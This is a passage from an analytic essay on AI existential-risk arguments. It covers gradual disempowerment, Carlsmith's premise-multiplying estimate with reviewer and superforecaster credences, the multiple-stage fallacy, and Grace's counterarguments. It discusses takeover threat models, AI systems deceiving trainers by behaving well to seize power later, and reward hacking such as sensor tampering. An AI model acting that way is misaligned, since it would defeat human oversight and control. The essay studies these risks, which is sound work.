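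In November 2026 the two announced a research organisation that will study this question among others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace. They want resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand shocks, to become the central defence against AI risks, with alignment as one of a broad set of measures. They also write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The 2025 essay had said that keeping control did not require drastic policy interventions. Both statements can be true, since the essay mainly opposed attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI. Even so, the newer statement makes it look less likely that humans will keep control by default, without working for it.

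### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tries to seize it and each one does what its owner asks.

The argument that humanity as a whole could lose control starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can all refuse to cooperate. States that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited how much harm they could do.

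The trouble begins when AI can do almost every job better or more cheaply. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. As a result:

1. Workers lose their income, and with it their influence as consumers.
2. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to keep citizens productive or satisfied.
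3. Automated police and soldiers replace people who might have refused an order.
4. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle even to meet basic needs. Prosperity could hide the danger, as in their simplified model, where wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

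The state could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so their welfare would depend on the state continuing to care about them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. They may even act before the technology arrives, as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

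He overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, redistribution and protest, and explain how each could fail. But he is right that they give resistance little chance of changing the outcome. His own argument is a reason to be less certain about the future, but not clearly a reason to expect a safer one, since social conflict could lead a government to restrict AI or to use more of it against protesters.

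Other skeptics doubt that people will become dispensable. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan argue that developers can design AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and that developers currently favour automation partly because of economic incentives and the culture of computer science. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a related point about government in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), denying that artificial general intelligence promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

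Gradual disempowerment is a good answer to skeptics who think that AI systems won't seek power, or that institutions would defeat a takeover. It involves no takeover, and the institutions themselves bring about the loss of control. But it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because it assumes that AI will replace people in nearly every role, including supervision. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to hurt companies that keep people in charge, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to hurt companies with poor control of their AI. Researchers could test these predictions by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, one of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

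| | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what ends up in control? | One AI system | One AI system or many | Economies, states and cultures that no longer need people |
| Must AI systems have bad goals? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must AI systems seek power? | Yes | Yes | No |

Gradual disempowerment, however, is a separate argument for a similar conclusion, not a defence of Carlsmith's. His Disempowerment premise assumes that misaligned systems have already sought power and done great damage, so a scenario without such systems needs its own probability. Nielsen (2025) similarly warns in *ASI existential risk* that people who find rogue AI implausible may wrongly dismiss existential risk, because the power AI gives to people is dangerous too. Gradual disempowerment could also be a reason to raise Carlsmith's 40 per cent, since a society that had already handed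 its economy and army to AI would find it harder to stop misaligned systems.

### Would it be a catastrophe?

Kulveit and colleagues think that disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if people lived comfortably, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. One could reply that AI successors might use those resources well. Carlsmith adapts his definition of existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, and it allows for this reply. Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of "humanity", so the end of human control is not automatically a catastrophe.

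Carlsmith considers several reasons for optimism about such successors. Sufficiently intelligent systems might all come to see what is right and act on it. They might learn that cooperation benefits them. They might also be conscious and happy, or share some human values, so that a future under their control would still contain much that is good.

He rejects the first reason on much the same grounds as Bostrom. A program designed to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He finds the second harder to assess, but notes that intelligent people have committed many atrocities, and that a system much stronger than humans would have little need for their cooperation. He mentions the third group only briefly. It may be the most promising, because it does not require intelligence to produce goodness, but nobody yet knows how to tell which AI systems are conscious.

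People might also survive forever in misery, a possibility that the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised in another commentary on the paper by Cappelen and colleagues. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that competition for resources would lead to this, because if it drove AI systems to push people down to subsistence, it would probably drive them to push people below it, and humanity would die out.

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may one day have just claims to political rights, but his main reply to the optimists is that people should share power only if they knowingly choose to. This is a strong reason for caution, because people can choose to share control later but cannot recover it once it is permanently lost. It is a weaker reason for putting Catastrophe at 95 per cent, since an outcome that nobody chose could still turn out well. A reader who thinks AI successors are as likely as not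 to create a good future could lower Catastrophe to 50 per cent. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, that would reduce his original estimate from about 5.1 to 2.7 per cent.

Carlsmith's distinction between a chosen and an imposed outcome is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment. People choose many of the steps, as when a company automates a department, a government buys an automated weapon, or somebody prefers an AI companion to a friend. But nobody has to choose the combined outcome of these decisions, and many of the people making them would be under pressure from competitors. By his standard, humanity would not have chosen to give up control, even though no AI system had taken it by force.

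## How far apart were the reviewers, and is it fair to multiply premises?

Carlsmith got his 5 per cent by multiplying his own credences in the premises. Open Philanthropy, his employer, sent a draft of the report to outside readers and asked them for criticisms and a probability for each premise. Twelve let Open Philanthropy publish their answers, two anonymously, and Carlsmith replied to some of them.

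### Who gave which numbers

Most reviewers, including Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), filled in a standard form called *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Soares wrote a separate essay, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The other reviewers included four philosophers (Tarsney, Thorstad, Ben Levinstein and David Wallace), two people who forecast AI progress (Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland), and Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside neural networks.

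The table gives their credences in per cent. As in Carlsmith's report, each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Reviewer | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
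| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | no answer | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
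| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The table omits an anonymous computer scientist who skipped Alignment Difficulty and put the overall risk below 0.001 per cent.

The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from two of Thorstad's figures, 0.1 per cent for Alignment Difficulty and 0.5 per cent for Disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and kept his other four, his estimate would have been about 0.7 per cent, higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's.

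Those two premises separate the worried from the unworried more generally. The three most worried people in the table gave at least 75 per cent for Alignment Difficulty and at least 80 for Disempowerment, while the three least worried gave at most 40 and 30. Estimates for Possibility range just as widely, from 10 to 90 per cent, but they divide people differently, since Thorstad's is close to Kokotajlo's. Nobody went below 50 on Incentives or Catastrophe except Thorstad, who gave 20 per cent for Incentives.

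### Why some reviewers were less worried

Garfinkel called Alignment Difficulty the most important point of disagreement. He asked readers to imagine a toy car that starts by either turning its engine on or leaving it off. With the engine on, the car can reach many more places, so this is the best first move for the vast majority of goals. But people who want the engine off can train the car to leave it off by giving it negative feedback whenever it turns the engine on. Adding a thousand possible speeds would make the engine far more useful without making the training any harder. So the number of goals an action serves is a poor guide to how hard it is to train a system not to take it.

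Real systems have many more ways to misbehave, and they have to generalise from their training examples. Garfinkel accepted that a robot trained to avoid doors with "EXIT" painted in green might walk through one with the word in red. But he thought only an extremely large failure of this kind would lead a system to take over the world after its trainers had consistently penalised every form of violence and coercion. Some accidents, such as plane crashes, are natural for a technology, and others are not. Someone could make trousers explode by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers leads to an explosion. Garfinkel considered it an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a crashing plane.

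Carlsmith replied that he did not expect trainers to reward visibly bad behaviour. He worried more that they would reward a system that behaved well only to gain power later. He agreed that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and said he would feel much better if he knew it could never happen. Much of the gap between his 40 per cent and Garfinkel's 15 therefore depends on how likely each thinks such deception is.

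Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for the three middle premises but thought people could stop misaligned systems much more easily than Carlsmith expected. He pointed out that other countries keep China in check, even though it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the second-largest military in the world and, in his view, bad aims. He expected a rogue AI to be kept in check by rival AI systems, very advanced AI built specifically for cyber defence and, if necessary, missile strikes on data centres.

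Carlsmith replied that rivalry among AI systems helps people only if people can still compete. He imagined several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be so evenly matched that none could dominate the others, while humans had no influence over any of them. I find this a good answer to the comparison with China, because the countries that restrain China are all run by humans.

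Aschenbrenner also gave only 50 per cent for Catastrophe. He reasoned that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, so the worlds in which AI takes over are mostly ones where its goals are only slightly off. Such an AI might maximise GDP and neglect opera, and living under it might feel like living under a political party one dislikes. Carlsmith thought that in most such worlds people would have tried to keep control and failed. Aschenbrenner named Disempowerment and Catastrophe as his main disagreements, but his lower figure for Possibility reduces his estimate more than either does.

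Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to human advantages other than intelligence. He also pointed out that people might hand power to AI voluntarily, and that humans are not especially power-seeking. Thorstad wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, a complaint he later developed into five challenges to the power-seeking theorems. He also doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent.

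Wallace's low estimate comes mainly from his 10 per cent for Possibility. He suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system at all, and doubted that they would teach it goals with anything as crude as training data. Developers have since used training data and rewards to build very capable agents whose behaviour they still cannot reliably explain. The low figures for Possibility are therefore hard to defend in late 2026. Raising that premise to 100 per cent and changing nothing else would increase Garfinkel's estimate from 0.4 to about 1.4 per cent, Aschenbrenner's from 0.5 to about 2, and Wallace's from 2 to about 17. Their other figures might have to rise as well. Aschenbrenner, for example, was optimistic partly because he expected APS systems to arrive late, when people would have more experience and better tools.

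### Why others were more worried

Kokotajlo expected APS systems by about 2030. He thought much of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, and that suitable ones could fail to occur in many ways. Even if they did occur, he did not expect an adequate response.

Soares praised the report's reasoning but thought 5 per cent was much too low. He expected alignment to be too hard to solve in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable system and somebody releasing one, though not harder than any technical problem people have ever faced. He also expected the people involved to behave more like the soldiers in *Catch-22* than the ones in *Saving Private Ryan*. In one of his scenarios, a company notices that its AI is drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrains it until the plans no longer show, and carries on.

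Soares also doubted that the world would get a trillion-dollar warning. A system able to do that much damage would probably be nearly able to kill everyone, so developers might pass from one level to the other very quickly. He also thought people would waste a warning if they got one. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and bet that it would not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith granted that this example is fairly compelling, but also mentioned Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which did far less damage and still provoked a strong reaction.

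In the same exchange, Carlsmith said he had been thinking about revising his figure for Disempowerment, because if AI can do a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to take over. Doubling that figure to 80 per cent would by itself raise his overall estimate to just over 10 per cent, about where he put it in May 2022, though he has not said that this was why he changed it.

Numbered premises did not always help the two sides find where they disagreed. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), Shah wrote that Soares's case for short timelines was structured so differently from Carlsmith's that it was hard to turn into specific disagreements with the report. He had the same difficulty with Soares's views on alignment.

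### What the superforecasters thought

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews of Carlsmith's report from 21 superforecasters, each working alone. It then put the questions on a shared platform, where they and other superforecasters could challenge one another and change their answers. The last row of this table gives the medians from May 2023.

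| | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Superforecasters, September 2022 | 67.5 | 85 | 50 | 30 | 13.5 | 76.5 | 0.3 |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Swapping halves of the argument shows how much each half matters. Their first three figures with his last three give

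80% × 90% × 58% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 10%

and his first three with their last three give

65% × 80% × 40% × 25% × 5% × 40% ≈ 0.1%

The second result is a hundredth of the first, so the two sides disagree mainly about what happens once people can build unsafe systems that look attractive.

Their disagreement is narrower still if we stop after the fourth premise. The superforecasters' first four figures imply about a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, compared with 13.5 per cent for Carlsmith. But the superforecasters thought people would almost certainly recover from such a disaster. They were also much less sure than Carlsmith that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, though that is largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record counts for less.

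On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6 per cent chance that, by 2200, loss of control over AGI would cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future, assuming AGI exists by 2070. Their optimism about Carlsmith's argument may therefore come partly from its earlier deadline.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put Trump's chance at 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky used Silver's article to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who gives each of six stages a 50 per cent chance and multiplies them gets 1.6 per cent, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

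Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky says the main mistake is to multiply absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. Silver probably judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, when he should have asked what he would think of Trump after watching him survive the earlier stages.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that governments and companies are competent. If they are, they have a 10 per cent chance of failing at each of two tasks, preventing a disaster and recovering from it. If they aren't, the chance is 90 per cent for each. Overall, each failure has a probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying the two gives 25 per cent. But the chance of both failures is 41 per cent, because the first failure is strong evidence of incompetence and raises the probability of the second to 82 per cent.

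People may also avoid high figures for fear of sounding overconfident. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75 per cent chance of the nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that this implies about 80 per cent for winning enough delegates and then 90 per cent for getting through the convention. Without the market, someone who gave that 90 per cent figure might have sounded overconfident.

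The opposite mistake is possible too, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. If a catastrophe could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the total probability is 10 per cent. Someone who overestimates each by only four percentage points will get 50 per cent.

### Carlsmith's other versions

Carlsmith knew about these problems and tried to reduce them by writing the argument in other ways. The shortest version has three premises about the period up to 2070:

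1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 per cent).
2. Safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (35 per cent).
3. The unsafe systems will disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20 per cent).

The product is again about 5 per cent. The second figure is lower than his usual 40 per cent because this version does not assume strong incentives, and without them people would be less tempted by an unsafe system.

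Carlsmith also reworded the premises as reasons why people might be safe. There is a 35 per cent chance that nobody can build APS systems in time. If somebody can, there is a 65 per cent chance that safe ones are not much harder to build. If safe ones are much harder to build, there is still an 80 per cent chance that the unsafe ones do not cause a catastrophe. Together these give about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He hoped the wording would help with people who think skepticism is a virtue and so give a low probability to any claim they are shown.

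These checks are fairly weak, because Carlsmith tried to make his figures agree across the versions and admitted he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would be to give different versions to different groups and compare their answers.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5 per cent came mostly from the method. Someone who is "reasonably uncertain" about every premise will get about 1.5 per cent from six premises and 12.5 per cent from three, and Carlsmith's answer lies between the two. Soares's own quick figures for the three-premise version gave 77 per cent, and his figures for the six-premise version gave 69 per cent, a drop in the direction he predicted even though he was on guard against the fallacy. But his 69 per cent also shows that six premises can still give a high answer. Most of the difference between Soares and Carlsmith comes from what they believe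 about AI and the people who build it.

### What would have to go right?

Soares was not satisfied with rewording the argument in positive terms, because any one of several conditions would still be enough for humanity to escape. He thought survival might instead require several things to go right together. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent for these conditions, which he stressed were not his own estimates, gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival.

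Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if one or more of the three were missing. A less competent research community could still solve an easy problem, for instance. If people had an even chance of surviving in those cases, and were sure to survive otherwise, their overall chance would be about 61 per cent. Soares's version has the same weakness as the one he criticises, because its result depends heavily on what the author counts as necessary.

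Lifland made a related argument by analogy with strategy board games. Good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. He thought people should plan for AI in the same way. One such position might be a world in which the main developers have agreed to slow down, safer AI systems watch for dangerous ones, and alignment research has made a lot of progress. People would then estimate how likely they are to reach a position like that and stay in it.

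Lifland's approach makes it harder to overlook how many developers there may be. Readers of Carlsmith's premises may picture a particular system and ask whether it would take over, but safety requires that nobody releases a system that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one did would be 64 per cent. Carlsmith agreed that this mattered but thought that win conditions in general were too broad for his report, because they also cover misuse, disappointing futures and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that they would make the project harder. His own six probabilities multiply to 30 per cent, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 per cent.

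Carlsmith thought the right way to divide up the future depended on the claim. The claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them requires several unlikely events. For other claims, a single cause may explain most of the steps, and he thought a good argument should make that cause a premise. For AI, the candidates he considered included a fast take-off and general incompetence in society's response.

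### When the numbers do not match

One way to look for the fallacy is to multiply the probabilities a person gives the premises and compare the result with their overall estimate. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to about 44 per cent, but he put the risk at 65 per cent. Six premises at 87 per cent each give about 43 per cent, and six at 93 per cent give about 65 per cent, so underestimating each premise by six percentage points would explain the gap. Some of the gap might also come from catastrophes that do not fit the premises, such as a system that escapes before anyone deploys it.

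The superforecasters' premise estimates for May 2023 multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but their overall median was 1 per cent. This gap is proportionally larger, but it is weaker evidence of the fallacy because medians do not multiply the way one person's probabilities do. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 10 and 90 per cent, another gives 90 and 10, and the third gives 50 and 50. The median for each premise is 50 per cent, so the medians multiply to 25 per cent. But the three people's own products are 9, 9 and 25 per cent, with a median of 9. In September 2022 the superforecasters' mismatch was in the opposite direction, since their premise estimates multiplied to 0.9 per cent and their overall median was 0.3.

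Some superforecasters' answers are harder to explain. One gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to about 0.4 per cent, but gave an overall estimate of 15 per cent. Another's probabilities multiply to less than 0.01 per cent, compared with an overall estimate of 5 per cent. They may have judged the later premises without assuming the earlier ones, or taken the overall question to include other catastrophes. Either way, it would be unwise to quote the product or the overall estimate without the other.

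Multiplying premises is fair if each credence is truly conditional on the earlier premises, and the result is a lower bound on the total risk. The superforecasters' answers suggest that even experienced forecasters can find it difficult to give such conditional credences. Asking for a direct estimate as well takes little effort, and a large mismatch between that estimate and the product is a good reason to re-examine the premises. Good Judgment asked its forecasters whether their two estimates differed, and in which direction.

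### A case without a chain of probabilities

Yudkowsky and Soares avoided the problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by not multiplying premises. The book defends a single conditional claim, that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone will die. It argues through analogies, parables and a long story about an AI takeover. The argument relies on the idea that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. When a beginner plays chess against a leading program, for example, anyone can predict the winner even though nobody can predict the moves.

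In Carlsmith's terms, the book assumes that people build the dangerous systems and treats the later premises as nearly certain. This avoids artificially low figures and suits a claim whose steps might share a cause. But it leaves readers to work out which step they doubt, a job Carlsmith had done for them.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith's review of one of the book's central arguments, is part of a series of essays on solving the alignment problem. He thinks people need enough control over AI systems' motivations and options to use the systems' labour safely. A system could meet that standard without closely sharing human values, as long as it does not try to take power when it has the chance. This is a strong objection to the book's near-certainty of catastrophe, because strange motives lead to catastrophe only if a system acts on them in situations it encounters.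 The objection is less reassuring about systems too powerful for anyone to correct, which worry Yudkowsky and Soares most.

In his earlier exchange with Soares, Carlsmith questioned the idea of one irreversible moment of deployment. He expected developers to release systems in limited settings, learn from what went wrong and withdraw them if necessary. He worried that picturing a "big red deploy button" would make people forget how much they could learn during deployment.

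AI companies have adopted part of Carlsmith's approach. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic set out explicit claims to support its view that the risk from its deployed models was very low, and METR reviewed the reasoning. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Readers can dispute these claims one at a time, as they can with Carlsmith's premises. However, Anthropic did not multiply probabilities to reach its conclusion, and it assessed particular models rather than all AI up to 2070. Carlsmith's conclusion needs all six premises, whereas several of Anthropic's claims offer partly separate reasons to think sabotage is unlikely, so some of the case for safety can still hold if one of them is wrong.

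## What do argument maps and lists of objections add?

Argument maps and lists of objections can include doubts that fit poorly into Carlsmith's format. He arranged his six premises in a single chain, so a reader has to express any doubt as a lower probability for one of them. But a reader may find every premise plausible and still suspect that the same reasoning would prove something absurd in another case. Another may think that humanity could lose control in a way the premises leave out.

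### Sixteen gaps

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, summarised the case as she knew it from countless conversations and various reading ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Her outline has three claims:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If those systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
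3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it.

"Superhuman" here means only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Grace listed two gaps in the first claim, four in the second and nine in the third, and made one objection to the argument as a whole. She thought some of the gaps could probably be filled. For each gap, she described what the world might look like if it mattered. In one of these worlds, AI systems plan Walmart's strategy and forecast its markets but rarely do anything shocking, because they behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable and do not try to optimise the universe for it.

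The gaps in the first two claims mostly concern matters covered earlier, such as how single-minded useful AI has to be and how close to human values is close enough. Many of the gaps in the third claim concern the link between intelligence and power. Grace compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because he benefits from what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Expecting a system slightly cleverer than one person to outdo a whole society's weapons research is therefore wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

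Grace also doubted that intelligence reliably beats other advantages, such as money, allies and legal rights. By the estimate she cited, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elephants also do not rule gnats, though this example is weaker than it looks because the two hardly compete. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. For example, no machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses.

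She concluded that AI risk was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Would the same argument condemn corporations?

Grace's objection to the whole argument was to run it again with corporations in place of AI systems:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable.
2. The outcomes that corporations want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. A company that cares only about revenue might be useful until it has enough influence to harm society openly, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goals.
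3. If most corporations have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because corporations can do far more than individuals and will gradually gather power and resources.

Corporations cause harm, but few people expect them to destroy humanity. If the reasoning is equally good for AI and for corporations, and its conclusion is false for corporations, the reasoning must be faulty or incomplete.

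A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and that they may be less intelligent or less consistent than advanced AI would be. Grace accepted that a relevant difference might exist, but replied that the argument then has to include it. The objection leaves open whether AI is safe, but it shows that three claims about goals and superior ability are not enough. The argument also needs a premise that explains why AI systems would escape the limits that have so far contained companies.

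### Filling the gaps by changing the argument

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied to Grace point by point. They thought earlier work had already dealt with most of the gaps she identified, or that the gaps disappeared in a slightly different version of the argument.

Jenner and Treutlein's answer about corporations supplies a missing premise. A corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because it employs a small share of all people, and those people have partly different aims and coordinate badly. AI systems, in their view, have no such limit. This is a good answer if AI capability keeps growing, and they made that growth part of the argument. They argued that people will keep building more capable systems until some can disempower humanity, rather than asking what a slightly superhuman system could do.

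That change addresses several gaps at once. The examples of Alice, von Neumann and the Manhattan Project give reasons to think that the first superhuman system will not take over the world, but not that no later system could. The change also raises the question of why people would keep building more capable systems. Jenner and Treutlein answered that goals become harder to achieve when rivals have AI too. For example, if one party has an excellent AI system for placing advertisements, the other needs a better one to win an election.

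Jenner and Treutlein also redefined a goal-directed system as one that fairly reliably brings about some objective, whether or not it maximises anything. Grace had imagined a system made of a huge number of simple reflexes ("if the body is in the hallway, move north") that tidies a house without looking for new ways to do it. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that such a system could be safe for easy tasks. But they argued that if all of humanity currently can't achieve an objective, a system that achieves it must find a new way to do so, and many new ways involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

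On values, they conceded part of Grace's point, and the concession can be made exact. Let *U* measure how good an outcome really is and *U′* how good the system thinks it is, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If *s\** is the truly best outcome and *s′* is the one the system chooses, then

*U*(*s′*) ≥ *U′*(*s′*) − ε ≥ *U′*(*s\**) − ε ≥ *U*(*s\**) − 2ε

so people lose at most 2ε. The errors that worried Jenner and Treutlein are different. They are tiny for most outcomes and enormous for a few, as when a system trained on human approval gives a high score to hacking the sensors so that everything looks fine. Grace had pointed out that AI learns to draw faces without forgetting the nose. They replied that drawing typical faces is easier than searching for the highest score, and that the image a face detector scores highest is not a face.

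One reader found a weakness in their main change. The level of ability needed to take over the world will rise as people improve their defences, and people may have AI systems on their side. Weapons have made individual soldiers far more powerful over the centuries, yet no single soldier can take over even a small city, because other soldiers have the same weapons. One of the two authors agreed that their reply had not dealt with this well, and suggested that AI systems might instead stay within the law while people found it increasingly hard to get what they wanted. This shifts the argument from a takeover towards something like gradual disempowerment.

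### What a map can show

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reader's response to the essay, treats all three of her claims as cruxes, because giving up any of them would change the reader's overall view of the risk. In an argument that forms a chain, every premise is a crux in this sense. But if there are several routes to catastrophe, refuting one can leave most of the risk in place.

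Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that training gives powerful AI systems bad goals. If it does, they have a 50 per cent chance of taking over suddenly and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of being able to do so gradually. Each route then has a probability of 10 per cent. Someone who treated the routes as unrelated would put the chance of at least one at 19 per cent. The right answer is 15 per cent, because both depend on the same assumption about training:

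20% × (1 − 50% × 50%) = 15%

If a critic proved that a sudden takeover was impossible, the risk would fall only to 10 per cent. If better training halved the chance of bad goals, the risk would fall to 7.5 per cent. With a map that shows both routes starting from the same assumption, people can see which question is more worth settling.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, tried to map the whole debate in this way. Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues described it in a 2022 summary report, building on an earlier diagram of cruxes by Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each node is a claim or question, such as whether AI progress will be discontinuous or whether training will produce learned optimisers. An arrow connects one node to another if the answer to the first affects the probability of the second. Users can enter probabilities, and software uses them to calculate the probability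 of outcomes such as a loss of human control.

This is difficult because it takes so many judgements. A claim that depends on five yes-or-no questions needs 32 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of answers, while Carlsmith needed six for his whole argument. Even superforecasters seem to have struggled with those six. The 2022 report presented the structure and an initial software version, so MTAIR mainly produced a guide to the disagreements, not a new estimate of the risk.

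### Ten arguments and a poll

Grace had written her essay partly to prepare for a set of reference pages at AI Impacts, the research project that published the essay. One result was AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), which presents each argument as a few premises with selected counterarguments.

| Argument | Main idea | A listed counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI agents with bad goals gain control | The argument seems to apply to corporations too |
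| Second species | AI will dominate people as people dominate animals | Human dominance may come from shared culture, not individual intelligence |
| Loss of control through inferiority | People leave most decisions to AI because it decides better | Far superior software has not generally disempowered its users |
| Loss of control through speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may also speed up human participation |
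| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people create a future that others would find catastrophic | Anything that empowers people has this problem |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up and spreads other dangerous technologies | People may develop a dangerous technology and not use it |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how the systems work, so they may do great harm | People have long used biological products without fully understanding them |
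| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
| Large impacts | Very large changes tend to bring large risks | "Large impacts" is too vague |
| Expert opinion | The median expert often gives a probability of 0.4 to 5 per cent | These experts have no proven skill at such long-range forecasts |

Carlsmith's premises cover mainly the first argument. The arguments about human non-alignment and catastrophic tools do not require AI systems to have goals of their own, so completely refuting Carlsmith would not refute them. But AI Impacts warns in a footnote that the arguments often concern the same scenarios and use the same evidence, so the ten are not all independent reasons for concern.

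Expert opinion is the clearest case. One reader pointed out that the experts must have been convinced by something other than expert opinion. Someone who weighs the other nine arguments and then gives the experts' view full weight would therefore count much of the same evidence twice. But for someone who cannot judge those arguments, the experts' view may be the most useful entry on the list. Another reader was surprised that respondents to the accompanying poll ranked it the least compelling of the ten.

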